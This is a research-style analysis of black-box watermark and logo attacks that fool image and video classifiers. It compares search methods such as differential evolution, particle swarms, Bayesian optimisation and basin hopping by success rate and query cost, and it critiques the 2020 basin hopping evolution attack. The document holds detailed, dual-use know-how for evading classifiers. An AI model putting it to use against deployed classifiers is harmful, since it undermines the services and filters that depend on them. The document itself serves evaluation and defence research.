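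If occlusion causes the errors, the patch and the logo should fool the classifier about equally often at any given position, and both should do so most often on the object. If competing evidence or a shortcut causes them, the logo should fool the classifier more often than the patch at every position, including on the background. If the causes are mixed, both should succeed more often on the object, and the logo should still succeed more often than the patch.

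The patch's colour should match the logo's average colour, because the change to a pixel depends on contrast as well as opacity. Even then, a solid patch hides more of the picture than the logo does, because it fills the logo's gaps. Cutting the logo into small tiles and shuffling them would avoid this, since it keeps the colours and the covered area but destroys the letters and the overall shape.

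Swapping the logo for a blank patch in the same position favors the logo, because the search chose that position for the logo. On a picture where the attack only just succeeded, almost any substitute would fail. A fair test runs a separate search for the patch, with the same number of queries, and compares the two success rates. If the logo succeeds on 69% of pictures and the blank patch on 65%, the design of the logo contributes little.

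Jia and colleagues tested the logo in other positions for their layer analysis, but they don't report testing a blank patch to control for occlusion. *Web Artifact Attacks*, a study of vision-language models, does control for occlusion in its scoring.

Alavi's experiments show that leaving out a control of this kind can mislead. He tested whether suspected shortcuts affected a network by editing them and measuring the change in its scores. At first he compared each change with those caused by small edits such as flips and crops. The test then also confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, which were edits of the same kind as the real ones but should have made no difference, such as swapping one water background for another. When he used such placebos for the comparison instead, the false confirmations fell to zero. He made that correction after seeing the results, but the same problem can arise with watermarks,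 because any large mark can change a classifier's scores.

Comparing the logo with a blank patch can't separate a shortcut from ordinary competing evidence, because the logo should fool the classifier more often than the patch in either case. The wrong labels would help distinguish the two. If they cluster in classes such as "book jacket", the network is probably responding to a real resemblance, while a cluster in classes such as "broom" would make a shortcut more likely. A firmer test would be to remove the watermarked photographs from the training set, train the same network again and repeat the attack.

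## How can a search find a working watermark with few queries?

An attacker can use the classifier's scores to tell better logo positions from worse ones without knowing whether the logo works by hiding the object or by resembling something else. The number of queries needed to find a setting that changes the label matters in practice because queries take time and often cost money, and a long run of similar ones can expose the attacker.

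The search by Jia and Cao looks for the position (p, q) and opacity α that minimise f_t, the probability of the correct class.

This objective only approximates the attacker's goal, which is a wrong label. For example, a photograph might score 0.50 for "tabby" and 0.40 for "tiger cat". One watermark setting might move these scores to 0.42 and 0.45, which changes the label. Another might lower "tabby" to 0.30 but spread the rest over many classes, so that "tabby" still has the highest score. The second setting does better on the objective, although only the first produces a wrong label. A sensible search therefore checks the label after every query and stops at the first wrong one.

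### Three unknowns instead of 150,528

A gradient gives the direction in which the score falls fastest. The simplest way to estimate it from queries is to change one unknown at a time and see how the score changes. This takes one query for the starting point and one for each unknown, so a watermark with three unknowns needs four queries, while free noise on a 224 × 224 colour picture needs 150,529. The gap is even wider for a grid search with ten values per unknown, which has 1,000 points for a watermark and 10^150,528 for noise.

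Some noise attacks need far fewer queries than others. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) describes earlier methods that needed tens to hundreds of thousands of queries per picture on ImageNet, and one that averaged about 1,000.

### Many local minima, in whole-pixel steps

A local minimum is a setting that gives a lower score than all its neighbours, although a better setting exists elsewhere. A logo over a dog's ear may lower the score more than the same logo a few pixels to either side, while a logo over the muzzle would lower it much more. A search that only accepts moves to a lower score stops at the ear. Jia and Cao found that plain basin hopping, which alternates random jumps with local descents, usually got stuck in a local minimum and failed to fool the classifier.

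Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, looked for local optima in noise attacks. Their local search raises one randomly chosen pixel value at a time, keeps the change if the objective gets no worse, and stops when the label changes. It then shrinks each change as far as possible without restoring the correct label. Repeated runs on the same picture produced different alterations of varying quality, which they take as proof of many local optima. These differences aren't conclusive, because a random search that stops at its first success would end in different places even if there were only one minimum.

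A closer comparison is *Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021), which attacked face recognition with ordinary stickers, changing only their position and rotation. It first tested one sticker at every allowed position on 1,000 faces from each of two collections. Among the faces that the sticker could disguise, the working positions formed clusters on 96.5% in one collection and 97.8% in the other. About 60% of these faces had a single cluster and about 37% had several. Near the centre of a cluster, the probability assigned to the correct person rose steadily with distance from the centre.

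If watermarks behave like the stickers, a search benefits from checking positions next to a good one, but also needs several starting points in case the nearest dip contains no working position. The comparison is inexact because the stickers were opaque and could not cover the eyes or mouth.

Gradient estimates can also fail because a watermark moves in whole pixels. Optimisation software often estimates a slope by changing an unknown by a tiny amount. If it compares p = 40 with p = 40.001 and the blending program rounds both to 40, the two pictures are identical. The estimated slope is then exactly zero, and the search may stop as if it had reached a minimum. Opacity has a milder version of this problem, because pixel values are also whole numbers and rounding usually removes the effect of a tiny change in α. Steps of at least one pixel avoid the false zero, though they give only a rough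 slope.

### Random sampling as the baseline

The simplest search picks settings at random until one works. The total of about 2.9 million settings for a 56-pixel logo hardly affects the cost. What matters is the share of settings that fool the model, ρ. The chance that n random tries all miss is (1 − ρ)^n, so a 95% chance of at least one hit takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ρ)

tries, rounded up. That is 59 tries if 5% of the settings work, 149 if 2% work, 299 if 1% work and 2,995 if 0.1% work. The average number of tries is lower, at 1/ρ, which is 20 for a share of 5% and 50 for 2%.

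A method should be called query-efficient only if it beats these numbers. The formula also helps an attacker decide when to stop searching, since 299 misses in a row would be unlikely if at least 1% of the settings worked.

Jia and Cao don't report ρ for any picture, so the baseline for their attack is unknown. Someone with the model on their own computer could easily measure it by trying several hundred random settings per picture and counting how many fool the classifier. ρ surely varies a lot between pictures. If the classifier barely gets a photograph right, a logo placed almost anywhere may change the label, so a clever search would have no advantage over random guessing.

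### Differential evolution

Differential evolution keeps a group of candidate settings, called the population, and uses the differences between them to make new ones. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) credits the method to Storn and Price (1997). Its best-known use against image classifiers is the attack by Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, which changes a single pixel. A candidate there consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. The search runs as follows:

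1. Draw 400 random candidates and query the model with each.
2. For each candidate, pick three others at random and make a child, x₁ + F × (x₂ − x₃), with F set to 0.5.
3. Query the model with the child. The child replaces its parent if it scores better, and otherwise the parent stays.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 100 generations, or until the score passes a set threshold.

(The formula printed in the paper has a plus sign between x₂ and x₃, where the standard method has a minus.)

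The same arithmetic works for a watermark. Suppose the three chosen settings, written as (p, q, α), are (40, 100, 150), (90, 60, 180) and (70, 80, 120). The difference between the last two is (20, −20, 60). Adding half of it to the first setting gives a child at (50, 90, 180). The differences are large while the population is spread out and shrink as it gathers in one area, so the search moves from large steps to small ones without a preset schedule. Because each child competes only with its own parent, candidates in different areas can survive, which makes the search less likely to get stuck in a local minimum.

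The one-pixel attack needs many queries. Su and colleagues report averages of 12,400 to 20,000 for three networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 × 32 pixels, and 25,600 for an ImageNet network. The ImageNet searches stopped early only when the probability of the correct class fell below 5%, so some of those queries may have come after the label had changed. Even so, having only five unknowns did not keep the count low. A single pixel rarely changes a label, so ρ is small.

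In Su and colleagues' comparison, differential evolution beat random search on the three CIFAR-10 networks, with success rates of 64% to 73% compared with 16% to 50% for random search. It's hard to say how fair the comparison was, because they state that both methods had 80,000 evaluations but also describe the random search as 100 attempts per picture.

Differential evolution starts with a random sample, so it can't outperform random sampling until the second generation. If at least 0.75% of the settings work, a first generation of 400 has at least a 95% chance of including one that works. On an easy picture, a population of that size would waste most of its queries unless the search checked the label after each one.

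Wei and colleagues used a smaller population of 120, for up to 30 generations, and made two changes to the method. The first uses the clusters by trying neighbouring positions in eight directions around the best candidates in each generation and keeping the best neighbour as the child. The second is needed because the right person's score can be low without the label being wrong. Once the gap between the two highest-ranked people becomes small, the search raises the runner-up's probability as well as lowering the right person's.

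The table gives their results for one sticker on FaceNet, a face recognition network.

| Search | Faces misidentified | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain differential evolution | 29% | 1,107 |
| With the change of objective | 42% | 764 |
| With the neighbour search | 55% | 871 |
| With both | 76% | 478 |
| Every position at 30 angles, until one works | 80% | 11,640 |

The full method found almost everything that the exhaustive search found, with about 4% of the queries. But the comparison doesn't include random sampling, and plain differential evolution may be a weak baseline. It used 120 candidates and 30 generations, or about 3,600 queries per face. That many random draws would have a 97% chance of finding a working setting on any face where just 0.1% of the settings work. Plain differential evolution missed well over half of the faces that the exhaustive search could fool. Either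 working settings were extremely rare on those faces, or random sampling would have done better.

The way the search stored positions may be part of the problem. Wei and colleagues numbered the allowed positions in a single list, and differential evolution did arithmetic on those numbers. Positions that touch on the face can be far apart in the list, so half the difference between two numbers has little geometric meaning. The neighbour search avoids this by working on the face itself, and a watermark search can avoid it by keeping p and q as separate numbers.

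### Particle swarms

In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate is a particle that moves through the space of settings with a velocity. It remembers the best setting it has visited, and all particles know the best setting that any of them has found. After each round of queries, the velocity and position of every particle change:

new velocity = w × velocity + c₁r₁ × (own best − position) + c₂r₂ × (swarm's best − position)

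new position = position + new velocity

Here w controls how much of its old velocity a particle keeps, c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two pulls, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. For example, in the horizontal direction, a particle at p = 40 might be moving right by 6 pixels per round, with its own best position at 50 and the swarm's best at 90. With w = 0.5, c₁ = c₂ = 1 and both random numbers at 0.5, the new velocity is 3 + 5 + 25 = 33, and the particle moves to 73. Remembering the best positions helps the search concentrate quickly on a promising area, but the whole swarm can gather around a local minimum if the first promising setting it finds turns out to be poor.

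Zarzecki and Arabas cite a particle swarm attack with a reported success rate of 99.6% on CIFAR-10. It used fewer queries than an attack that estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time, but that method needs a large number of queries.

Consensus-based optimization, a newer relative of particle swarm optimization, replaces the swarm's single best setting with an average of all particles, weighted towards the better ones. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) compared it with evolution strategies, which sample around a central point and move that point towards the better samples. Consensus-based optimization did better in untargeted attacks on ImageNet and targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but it was the worst of the methods compared in targeted attacks on ImageNet. These attacks used noise,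 so the ranking might be different again for a watermark search with three unknowns.

### Bayesian optimisation

Differential evolution and particle swarms use each answer for a simple comparison and then largely discard it. Bayesian optimisation keeps every answer and uses all of them to choose the next query. It suits problems where queries are limited but computation is plentiful. *GRAPE* (2026) calls black-box attacks a natural fit for this reason, although its own tests involve noise with 784 and 1,024 unknowns.

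The steps are:

1. Query a few settings and record the scores.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to them. This is a statistical model that predicts, for each untried setting x, an expected score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). It assumes that similar settings have similar scores, so the uncertainty is small near settings already tried and grows with distance.
3. Calculate for each untried setting how much it can be expected to improve on the best score so far.
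4. Query the setting with the largest expected improvement, add the answer to the record and return to step 2.

Co and colleagues use the standard formula for step 3,

EI(x) = σ(x) × [γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)], with γ = (best score − μ(x)) / σ(x)

where φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution and Φ is the area under it to the left of γ. Suppose the lowest probability found so far for the correct class is 0.40. A setting close to the best one has a predicted score of 0.35 and an uncertainty of 0.05, which gives an expected improvement of 0.054. Another setting, in a part of the picture that the search hasn't tried, has a worse prediction of 0.45 but an uncertainty of 0.20, and its expected improvement is 0.057. The search tries the unexplored area next. This is how the method balances following up good results against looking elsewhere.

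Co and colleagues applied it to patterns of Perlin noise, a texture from computer graphics. Four numbers set the appearance of a pattern, and no pixel could change by more than 16 levels. They attacked Inception v3 on pictures from ImageNet, left out those it already misclassified, and compared four searches. L-BFGS, a standard descent method, estimated its gradients from queries and restarted from a new random point when it got stuck. The bandit attack estimates gradients for noise over the whole picture rather than choosing a Perlin pattern.

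| Search | Query limit | Success rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 91.6% | 7.0 | 15 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 | 80 |
| L-BFGS | 100 | 71.7% | 19.8 | 42 |
| L-BFGS | 1,000 | 86.5% | 70.1 | 196 |
| Random patterns | 1,000 | 91.6% | 36.3 | 117 |
| Bandit attack | 100 | 36.7% | 29.0 | 74 |
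| Bandit attack | 1,000 | 73.6% | 224 | 429 |
| Bandit attack | 10,000 | 96.9% | 888 | 1,170 |

The last column is a calculation from the others and assumes that every failed attack used its full limit.

With the same limit of 1,000 queries, random patterns succeeded more often than the bandit attack and used far fewer queries. So most of the saving came from choosing a small set of effective patterns, and the search method added a further gain. L-BFGS did worse than random patterns because it wasted queries at poor local optima, which could also happen to any other watermark search that relies on descent.

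The seven-query figure probably doesn't apply to logos. Half of the Perlin patterns made Inception v3 misclassify at least 57.7% of the pictures, compared with 22.3% without noise, so a single random pattern had a good chance of working on many pictures. Small logos fail on a substantial share of pictures even after a search, which suggests a lower ρ. The principle is still promising for watermarks, since the Gaussian process can model a function of only three unknowns from a modest number of queries.

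### Comparing query counts

The last two columns of the table show that, at a limit of 1,000 queries, Bayesian optimisation needs less than a quarter as many queries as random patterns when only successes count, but about two thirds as many when failures count too. Most of the queries go to pictures on which the attack never succeeds. Reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 lowers Bayesian optimisation's success rate by about one percentage point and cuts its average over all pictures from 80 queries to 15. A lower limit can therefore reduce the number of queries more than a better search method does.

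Averaging queries over successful runs alone can also make a failing method look fast. In their CIFAR-10 test with the strictest limit on noise, Zarzecki and Arabas list differential evolution with an average of 1.0 queries. It succeeded in only 2.6% of runs, presumably on pictures that the classifier would have mislabeled after almost any alteration. Another method, which never succeeded, is listed with 0.0 queries. Two searches are comparable only if they are tested on the same pictures with the same maximum number of queries. The most informative result is the share of pictures on which each search has fooled the classifier after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries.

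The limit on the alteration has to match as well. In the same test, every optimiser almost always failed when a pixel could change by only 1% of the brightness range, but most fooled the classifier on the majority of pictures at 10% and 20%. Zarzecki and Arabas found that this limit mattered more than anything else they varied. A looser limit lets more settings work, so every method, including random sampling, needs fewer queries. Dai (2026), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images*, likewise describes existing query-efficient attacks as gaining their speed by making more noticeable changes.

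For watermarks, the corresponding limits are the mark's size, its maximum opacity and where it can go. A search that needs 50 queries with a logo covering nearly half the picture is not necessarily better than one that needs 500 with a logo covering a sixteenth. Comparing a watermark attack with a noise attack is even harder, because no watermark setting corresponds to an L∞ noise limit of 8 or 16.

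### When the model returns only a label

All the guided searches described so far need the probability of the correct class. If a service returns only a label, every setting that fails gives the same result. A logo that lowers the probability of "tabby" from 0.50 to 0.41 produces the same label as one that changes nothing. Differential evolution then has no basis for choosing a child over its parent, a swarm has no best setting to move towards, and the Gaussian process has no data except that the tried settings failed. Co and colleagues gave their search access to the probabilities for this reason.

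Random sampling works equally well without scores, because it uses only the label. Their table therefore gives a rough estimate of how many extra queries an attacker needs when scores are hidden. Successful attacks took about 36 queries on average with random patterns and 7 to 8 with Bayesian optimisation. For a watermark with ρ at 2%, a label-only attacker would still have a 95% chance of success within 149 queries. Scores matter much more when ρ is tiny, because a guided search can then follow a falling score towards a small cluster of successes that random tries would probably miss.

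Some label-only attacks start with a picture altered so heavily that the model already gets it wrong, then make the alteration smaller. Zarzecki and Arabas describe one, the boundary attack, which does this by taking random steps along the boundary between the right and wrong labels. A watermark attacker could similarly start with a large logo at the maximum permitted opacity, find a position that works, and then reduce the size or opacity for as long as the label stays wrong. Repeatedly halving the range would find the lowest working opacity between 100 and 200 in about seven queries, provided that a stronger mark in the same place always works at least as well as a weaker one.

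Labels can also provide a graded score if the attacker tests one setting on many pictures. Co and colleagues tried each noise pattern on 50 pictures and used the share of wrong labels as the score. Bayesian optimisation settled on a pattern within 100 evaluations, or 5,000 queries. With that pattern added, Inception v3 misclassified 71.4% of 5,000 other pictures, including those it would have got wrong anyway. That error rate matched the best 2% of random patterns.

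A photographer could use the same approach to choose one position and opacity for a whole batch of pictures. The logo would then stay in one place, as people expect, and further pictures would need no queries. The success rate would probably be lower than with a separate search for each picture, because the part of the picture that determines the label is rarely in the same place from one picture to the next.

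## How does basin hopping evolution work?

Basin hopping evolution (BHE), the search method used in the 2020 watermark attack, runs several basin hopping searches side by side, each from its own starting position and opacity. Basin hopping comes from chemistry, where there are far more possible answers than in the watermark attack and each takes far less effort to try.

### Basin hopping on clusters of atoms

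In *Global Optimization by Basin-Hopping and the Lowest Energy Structures of Lennard-Jones Clusters*, Wales and Doye (1997) looked for the lowest-energy arrangement of atoms in clusters of up to 110 atoms. The atoms in their model attract each other at a distance and repel each other up close, so the energy has many local minima. A cluster of 147 atoms has roughly 10^60 of them, according to an extrapolation they cite.

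Their search repeats three steps:

1. Jump: shift every coordinate of every atom by a random amount.
2. Descend: from there, follow the energy downhill to the nearest local minimum.
3. Accept the new minimum as the current one, or reject it and stay.

All the starting points that lead down to the same minimum form its basin, which gives the method its name. Since the search compares only the bottoms of basins, it works on a simplified landscape,

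Ẽ(X) = min{E(X)}

where E(X) is the energy of arrangement X and min{E(X)} is the energy at the end of a descent that starts from X. This landscape consists of flat steps, one for each basin, and its lowest point is the same as in the original.

An invented example shows why it helps to descend before comparing scores. Suppose the classifier's score for the correct class depends only on a logo's horizontal position p. The score dips to 0.42 at p = 30, rises to a ridge of 0.49 at p = 70 and falls to 0.25 at p = 110. A search at p = 30 that compares raw scores would reject a jump to p = 75, where the score is 0.48. Basin hopping first descends from p = 75 to the dip at p = 110, then compares 0.25 with 0.42, so it accepts the jump.

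### Accepting a worse result

Wales and Doye's search sometimes moves to a worse minimum on purpose. It follows the Metropolis criterion, which always accepts an improvement and accepts an increase with probability

e^(−increase / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. If the score rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the search accepts the change 37% of the time at T = 0.05 and less than 1% of the time at T = 0.01. A high temperature makes the search wander, and a low one can leave it stuck. *SPINEX-Optimization* (2024) lists the need to calibrate the temperature as a limitation of basin hopping, along with its dependence on a good method of descent.

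Jia and Cao drop the temperature. Their rule keeps the new minimum S in place of the current one V only if

f_t(S) ≤ f_t(V)

where f_t is the probability of the correct class. This is the Metropolis criterion at a temperature of zero. It leaves one setting fewer to tune, but the search can no longer reach a good basin by way of a slightly worse one. It has to land in a basin at least as good as the current one with a single jump.

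If followed literally, the pseudocode in the 2020 paper would accept every jump. It overwrites V with the landing point of the jump before the descent begins, so the test compares the end of the descent with its start, and a descent should never end higher than it started. The search would then move from minimum to minimum and return the last one, even if an earlier one was better. The accompanying text describes the usual comparison between minima, so this is probably a mistake in the notation.

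### The steps of BHE

BHE treats each setting (p, q, α) as a member of a population and its three numbers as genes. The search runs as follows:

1. Draw M random settings. The position can be anywhere that keeps the whole mark inside the picture, and α lies between 100 and 200.
2. Run basin hopping on each member X. This means one descent, followed by I rounds of jumping, descending and comparing. Call the result V.
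3. Make a child U by crossover. For each of the three numbers separately, take the value from V with probability CR and the value from X otherwise.
4. Query the model with U. The child replaces X if its score for the correct class is no higher, and otherwise X stays.
5. Stop if the best member's score is below a threshold ε, or if N generations have passed. Otherwise return to step 2.

Jia and Cao say that CR represents the degree of information exchange in the population, but their crossover formula mixes each member only with the result of that member's own search, so it exchanges nothing between members. In differential evolution, by contrast, a child combines three other members. Wales and Doye describe genetic algorithms for atomic clusters that also combine a population with local descents, but in which the structures mate with each other. BHE is closer to M separate basin hopping searches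 that share a stopping rule.

Crossover also changes little at Jia and Cao's setting of CR = 0.9. About 73% of children (0.9³) take all three numbers from V, and another 24% keep one number from the parent.

### One generation by hand

All the numbers in this example are invented. The host image is a photograph of a cat, 224 pixels square. Its score is 0.50 for the correct class, "tabby", and 0.40 for "tiger cat". The logo is 56 pixels square, so p and q can range from 0 to 168. The population has three members, I is 3, and the search stops when the score for "tabby" falls below ε = 0.10.

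Member A starts at (20, 30, 120) with a score of 0.47. The first descent takes it to (24, 34, 130), where the score is 0.45. Three rounds follow:

| Round | Jump lands at | Score | Descent ends at | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (60, 20, 140) | 0.48 | (55, 28, 150) | 0.43 | Keep, since 0.43 is below 0.45 |
| 2 | (30, 90, 160) | 0.49 | (34, 84, 165) | 0.46 | Reject and return to (55, 28, 150) |
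| 3 | (80, 60, 170) | 0.42 | (86, 66, 185) | 0.34 | Keep, since 0.34 is below 0.43 |

With the Metropolis criterion at T = 0.05, the search would have accepted the result of round 2 with a probability of 55%.

Basin hopping therefore returns V = (86, 66, 185) for member A. For the crossover, the search draws three random numbers between 0 and 1, say 0.31, 0.95 and 0.62. Only the second exceeds 0.9, so the child takes p and α from V but q from the parent. The child is U = (86, 30, 185), which is 36 pixels away from V. It replaces the parent because its score of 0.41 is better than the parent's 0.47.

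The other two members go through the same steps:

| Member | Parent X | After basin hopping, V | Child U | Next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (20, 30, 120), 0.47 | (86, 66, 185), 0.34 | (86, 30, 185), 0.41 | Child |
| B | (90, 100, 150), 0.36 | (96, 104, 170), 0.31 | (96, 104, 170), 0.31 | Child |
| C | (140, 40, 180), 0.44 | (150, 52, 190), 0.42 | (140, 52, 190), 0.46 | Parent |

The best member is now B at 0.31. That is above the threshold, so a second generation begins.

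Member A shows a weakness of the procedure. Basin hopping found a setting with a score of 0.34, but crossover turned it into one with 0.41, and selection compared only this child with the parent, so the 0.34 setting was lost. If that setting had also raised "tiger cat" to 0.45, the search would have discarded a working watermark, because the algorithm as printed checks only the scores of surviving members, not the label. With 1,000 classes, a score guarantees a wrong label only if it is below 0.001, since the highest of 1,000 probabilities can't be smaller than that. Checking the label after every query would fix both problems.

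### How far does a jump go?

Jia and Cao set how far a jump can go by adding r × d to the current setting, where d is a list of three random numbers from the standard normal distribution and r is a step size of 0.5. They don't give the unit of r, which greatly affects how the method behaves.

If the unit is one pixel (and one level of opacity), the jumps are tiny. Each of the three numbers would shift by less than half a unit about 68% of the time, and rounding would erase the shift. In 32% of jumps, this would happen to all three numbers and leave the picture unchanged. A given coordinate would move by two pixels or more only about once in 370 jumps, so the search could hardly ever leave a basin dozens of pixels wide.

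If r is instead a fraction of each number's range, a typical jump moves a 56-pixel logo by 84 pixels in each direction and changes the opacity by 50 levels, which is almost a fresh random start. Even from the middle of every range, about 68% of jumps would put at least one number outside its permitted range. The search then needs a rule for these cases, such as moving the number back to the limit, and the choice of rule affects how often the logo ends up at an edge.

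Wales and Doye adjusted their step size until the search accepted half of its moves. The resulting values were between 0.36 and 0.40, about a third of the distance at which two atoms neither attract nor repel each other. Jia and Cao report no such adjustment of their step size, r. They call it fixed in one place but give its "initial value" in another.

The starting point has a similar problem. The initialisation formula draws every member of the population at random, but the list of settings gives initial values of 0 for p, 0 for q and 100 for α, which put a faint logo in the top left corner. These values may belong to the plain basin hopping search used for comparison, since it needs only one start. They are also the lower ends of the three ranges, so they could be the minimum values in the formula for the random draw. If all members started in the corner, BHE would begin with M copies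 of one setting and lose the advantage of a population.

### What several starts add

That advantage can be large. Wales and Doye found the best arrangement of 75 atoms in only 4 of 100 runs, although each run had 5,000 steps and could accept worse results. A run succeeded only if its random starting arrangement lay in the right region. The other runs settled into a different family of structures and never left it, so extending them would probably have helped less than starting new ones.

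The formula for repeated random tries also applies to independent starts. With a 4% chance per start, at least one of ten starts succeeds 34% of the time. A watermark search should have better odds, because it has three unknowns and the 75-atom cluster has 225. If the chance per start were 30%, at least one of ten would succeed 97% of the time. Using several starts matters more for BHE than for the original method, because BHE's acceptance rule doesn't let it move through a worse basin to reach a better one.

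Jia and Cao credit both the multiple starts and the crossover with keeping the solutions diverse, and they report that BHE succeeds more often than plain basin hopping. They don't test the two separately, but their tuning experiment provides limited evidence about the crossover.

### The tuning table

To choose I and CR, Jia and Cao attacked ResNet101 with the logo of the 2020 ACM Multimedia conference at a scale of one quarter. The table gives the attack success rate for each combination.

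| CR | I = 2 | I = 3 | I = 4 | I = 5 | I = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.3% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 60.0% | 58.1% |
| 0.6 | 56.2% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 58.7% |
| 0.7 | 58.1% | 58.7% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 60.0% |
| 0.8 | 58.7% | 56.8% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.9 | 58.1% | 60.0% | 59.7% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| 1.0 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

They picked I = 3 and CR = 0.9, which reached 60.0%. Eight other combinations reached the same rate, but all needed more rounds of basin hopping.

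The settings make little difference. The rates in the table span 3.8 percentage points, and some of that is chance. Jia and Cao say they used 1,000 pictures, which would allow steps of 0.1 points, but 29 of the 30 rates are multiples of 1/160, truncated to one decimal place. If the test used 160 pictures, the best and worst combinations differ by six pictures.

In the bottom row, CR = 1.0, so the child is always an exact copy of V and there is no crossover. This row has the highest average, 59.7% compared with 59.3% for CR = 0.9 (both calculated from the cells). The difference is too small to show that crossover does harm, but nothing in the table suggests that it helps. Any gain BHE has over plain basin hopping more likely comes from the multiple starts or from a larger number of queries.

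Nine cells reach exactly 60.0%, and none is higher. This may be because this logo, at this size, can fool ResNet101 on only about 60% of the test pictures wherever it is placed, and most versions of the search find nearly all of them. If so, searches that use fewer queries might do as well. Trying several thousand random settings on each picture where BHE failed would test this explanation.

### Counting the queries

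The abstract of the 2020 paper claims that the attack needs only "a few queries", but the tables report success rates, and the paper never gives a query count. Readers can't calculate it either, because Jia and Cao don't state the population size M, the number of generations N, the threshold ε or the method of descent.

The structure of the algorithm does allow a formula. In each generation, every member needs one descent at the start and another after each of the I jumps, and the child needs one query. If a descent takes c queries on average, a generation costs

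M × ((I + 1) × c + 1)

queries. Estimating a slope for three unknowns takes four queries, so c = 20 allows for five small steps downhill. With M = 10 and I = 3, that makes 10 × (4 × 20 + 1) = 810 queries. Other assumptions give very different totals:

| Members M | Queries per descent c | One generation | Ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 205 | 2,050 |
| 10 | 20 | 810 | 8,100 |
| 20 | 40 | 3,220 | 32,200 |

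The descents use nearly all of the queries. Wales and Doye could run thousands of descents per cluster because they calculated the energy and its slope on their own computer, but an attacker has to query the classifier for every watermark they try. In the middle row of the table, raising I from 3 to 6 would increase the number of queries per generation from 810 to 1,410. In the tuning experiment, the same change raised the success rate by about one percentage point.

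The printed algorithm also checks its stopping rule only between generations, so it runs a full generation even when the first random logo fools the classifier. Random sampling would need only one query in that case. With 810 queries, it has a 95% chance of success if only 0.37% of the settings work.

The missing numbers also matter for the comparison with plain basin hopping. Jia and Cao gave that method 450 rounds. At 20 queries per descent, this comes to about 9,000 queries, as many as BHE makes in 11 generations with ten members. The two methods would have made the same number of jumps if M × N was 150, such as with ten members and 15 generations. That may be where the 450 comes from, but Jia and Cao don't explain it. If M × N was larger, part of BHE's higher success rate is the result of more tries. Jia and Cao say that they released their code, so anyone can run it with a counter around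 the classifier to find out how many queries the attack makes.

### Costs measured on video

The two teams that developed the video logo attacks did count queries when they ran the watermark attack for comparison. Cao and colleagues used the attack's default parameters and allowed up to 300,000 queries per video. Each row of the table covers two video classifiers.

| Videos | Success, untargeted | Average queries | Measured by |
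|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 46% and 48% | 182 and 572 | Cao and colleagues |
| HMDB-51 | 53% and 68% | 831 and 138 | Cao and colleagues |
| Kinetics-400 | 75% and 66% | 604 and 781 | Tang and colleagues |
| Kinetics-700 | 79% and 68% | 549 and 804 | Tang and colleagues |

These are the best available figures for how many queries the method uses, and they support the modest claim that the attack, when it works, tends to take hundreds of queries rather than thousands. Averages as low as 138 and 182 also suggest that the adapted version either used a small population and short descents or stopped as soon as the label changed.

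Cao and colleagues define the average query count as the number of queries needed to succeed, so it leaves out failed attacks. In their first UCF-101 test, the attack failed on 54% of the videos. If each failure had used a hypothetical 2,000 queries, the average over all videos would have been about 1,160 instead of 182. In the same test, their own attack averaged about 3,300 queries but succeeded on 97% of the videos, so the two averages aren't comparable.

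Cao and colleagues report that most of the failed searches settled at a poor score long before reaching the query limit. Either the search got stuck despite its multiple starts, or no setting of that watermark could have fooled the classifier on those videos. They attribute the low success rate to the larger size of video data and the transparency of the watermark, which fits the second explanation better.

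Targeted attacks almost always failed, succeeding 1% to 3% of the time in tests by Cao and colleagues and 2% to 4% of the time in tests on Kinetics videos by Tang and colleagues, who partly attribute the failures to the watermarks' transparency. A fixed design also leaves little room to imitate a chosen class, because adjusting three numbers can weaken the evidence for the right answer but can't draw a new object.

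### Basin hopping against random choice

None of these tests shows whether basin hopping is better than guessing. A related experiment compares the two, but it uses plain basin hopping instead of BHE. *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) attacks video classifiers with the kind of viewer comments that scroll across the picture on some video sites. It uses the same blending formula as Jia and Cao and searches over the position and opacity of four comments, 12 unknowns in total. An attempt counted as a failure if the comments overlapped.

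Their own method was reinforcement learning, in which a small network learns from the classifier's outputs where to put the comments. They compared it with basin hopping and random choice. They gave random choice as many tries as the reinforcement learning used queries, which averaged between 949 and 4,273.

| Videos and classifier | Basin hopping, success | Basin hopping, average queries | Random choice, success |
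|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, C3D | 65.8% | 10,473 | 68.8% |
| UCF-101, LRCN | 97.4% | 1,335 | 97.4% |
| UCF-101, I3D-Slow | 90.1% | 3,468 | 89.6% |
| HMDB-51, C3D | 81.4% | 6,358 | 83.3% |
| HMDB-51, LRCN | 94.9% | 1,617 | 93.9% |
| HMDB-51, I3D-Slow | 91.1% | 3,453 | 98.0% |

Random choice did better than basin hopping in three of the six tests, equally well in one, and worse by a point or less in the other two. In five of the six, it also had fewer tries than basin hopping had queries. The differences in success are mostly small given that each test used about 100 or 200 videos, but the extra queries clearly gave basin hopping no advantage. The descents are the likely reason, since each one uses queries to reach the bottom of a basin that may be useless. Co and colleagues found the same in their noise attacks, where repeated descents did worse than random patterns.

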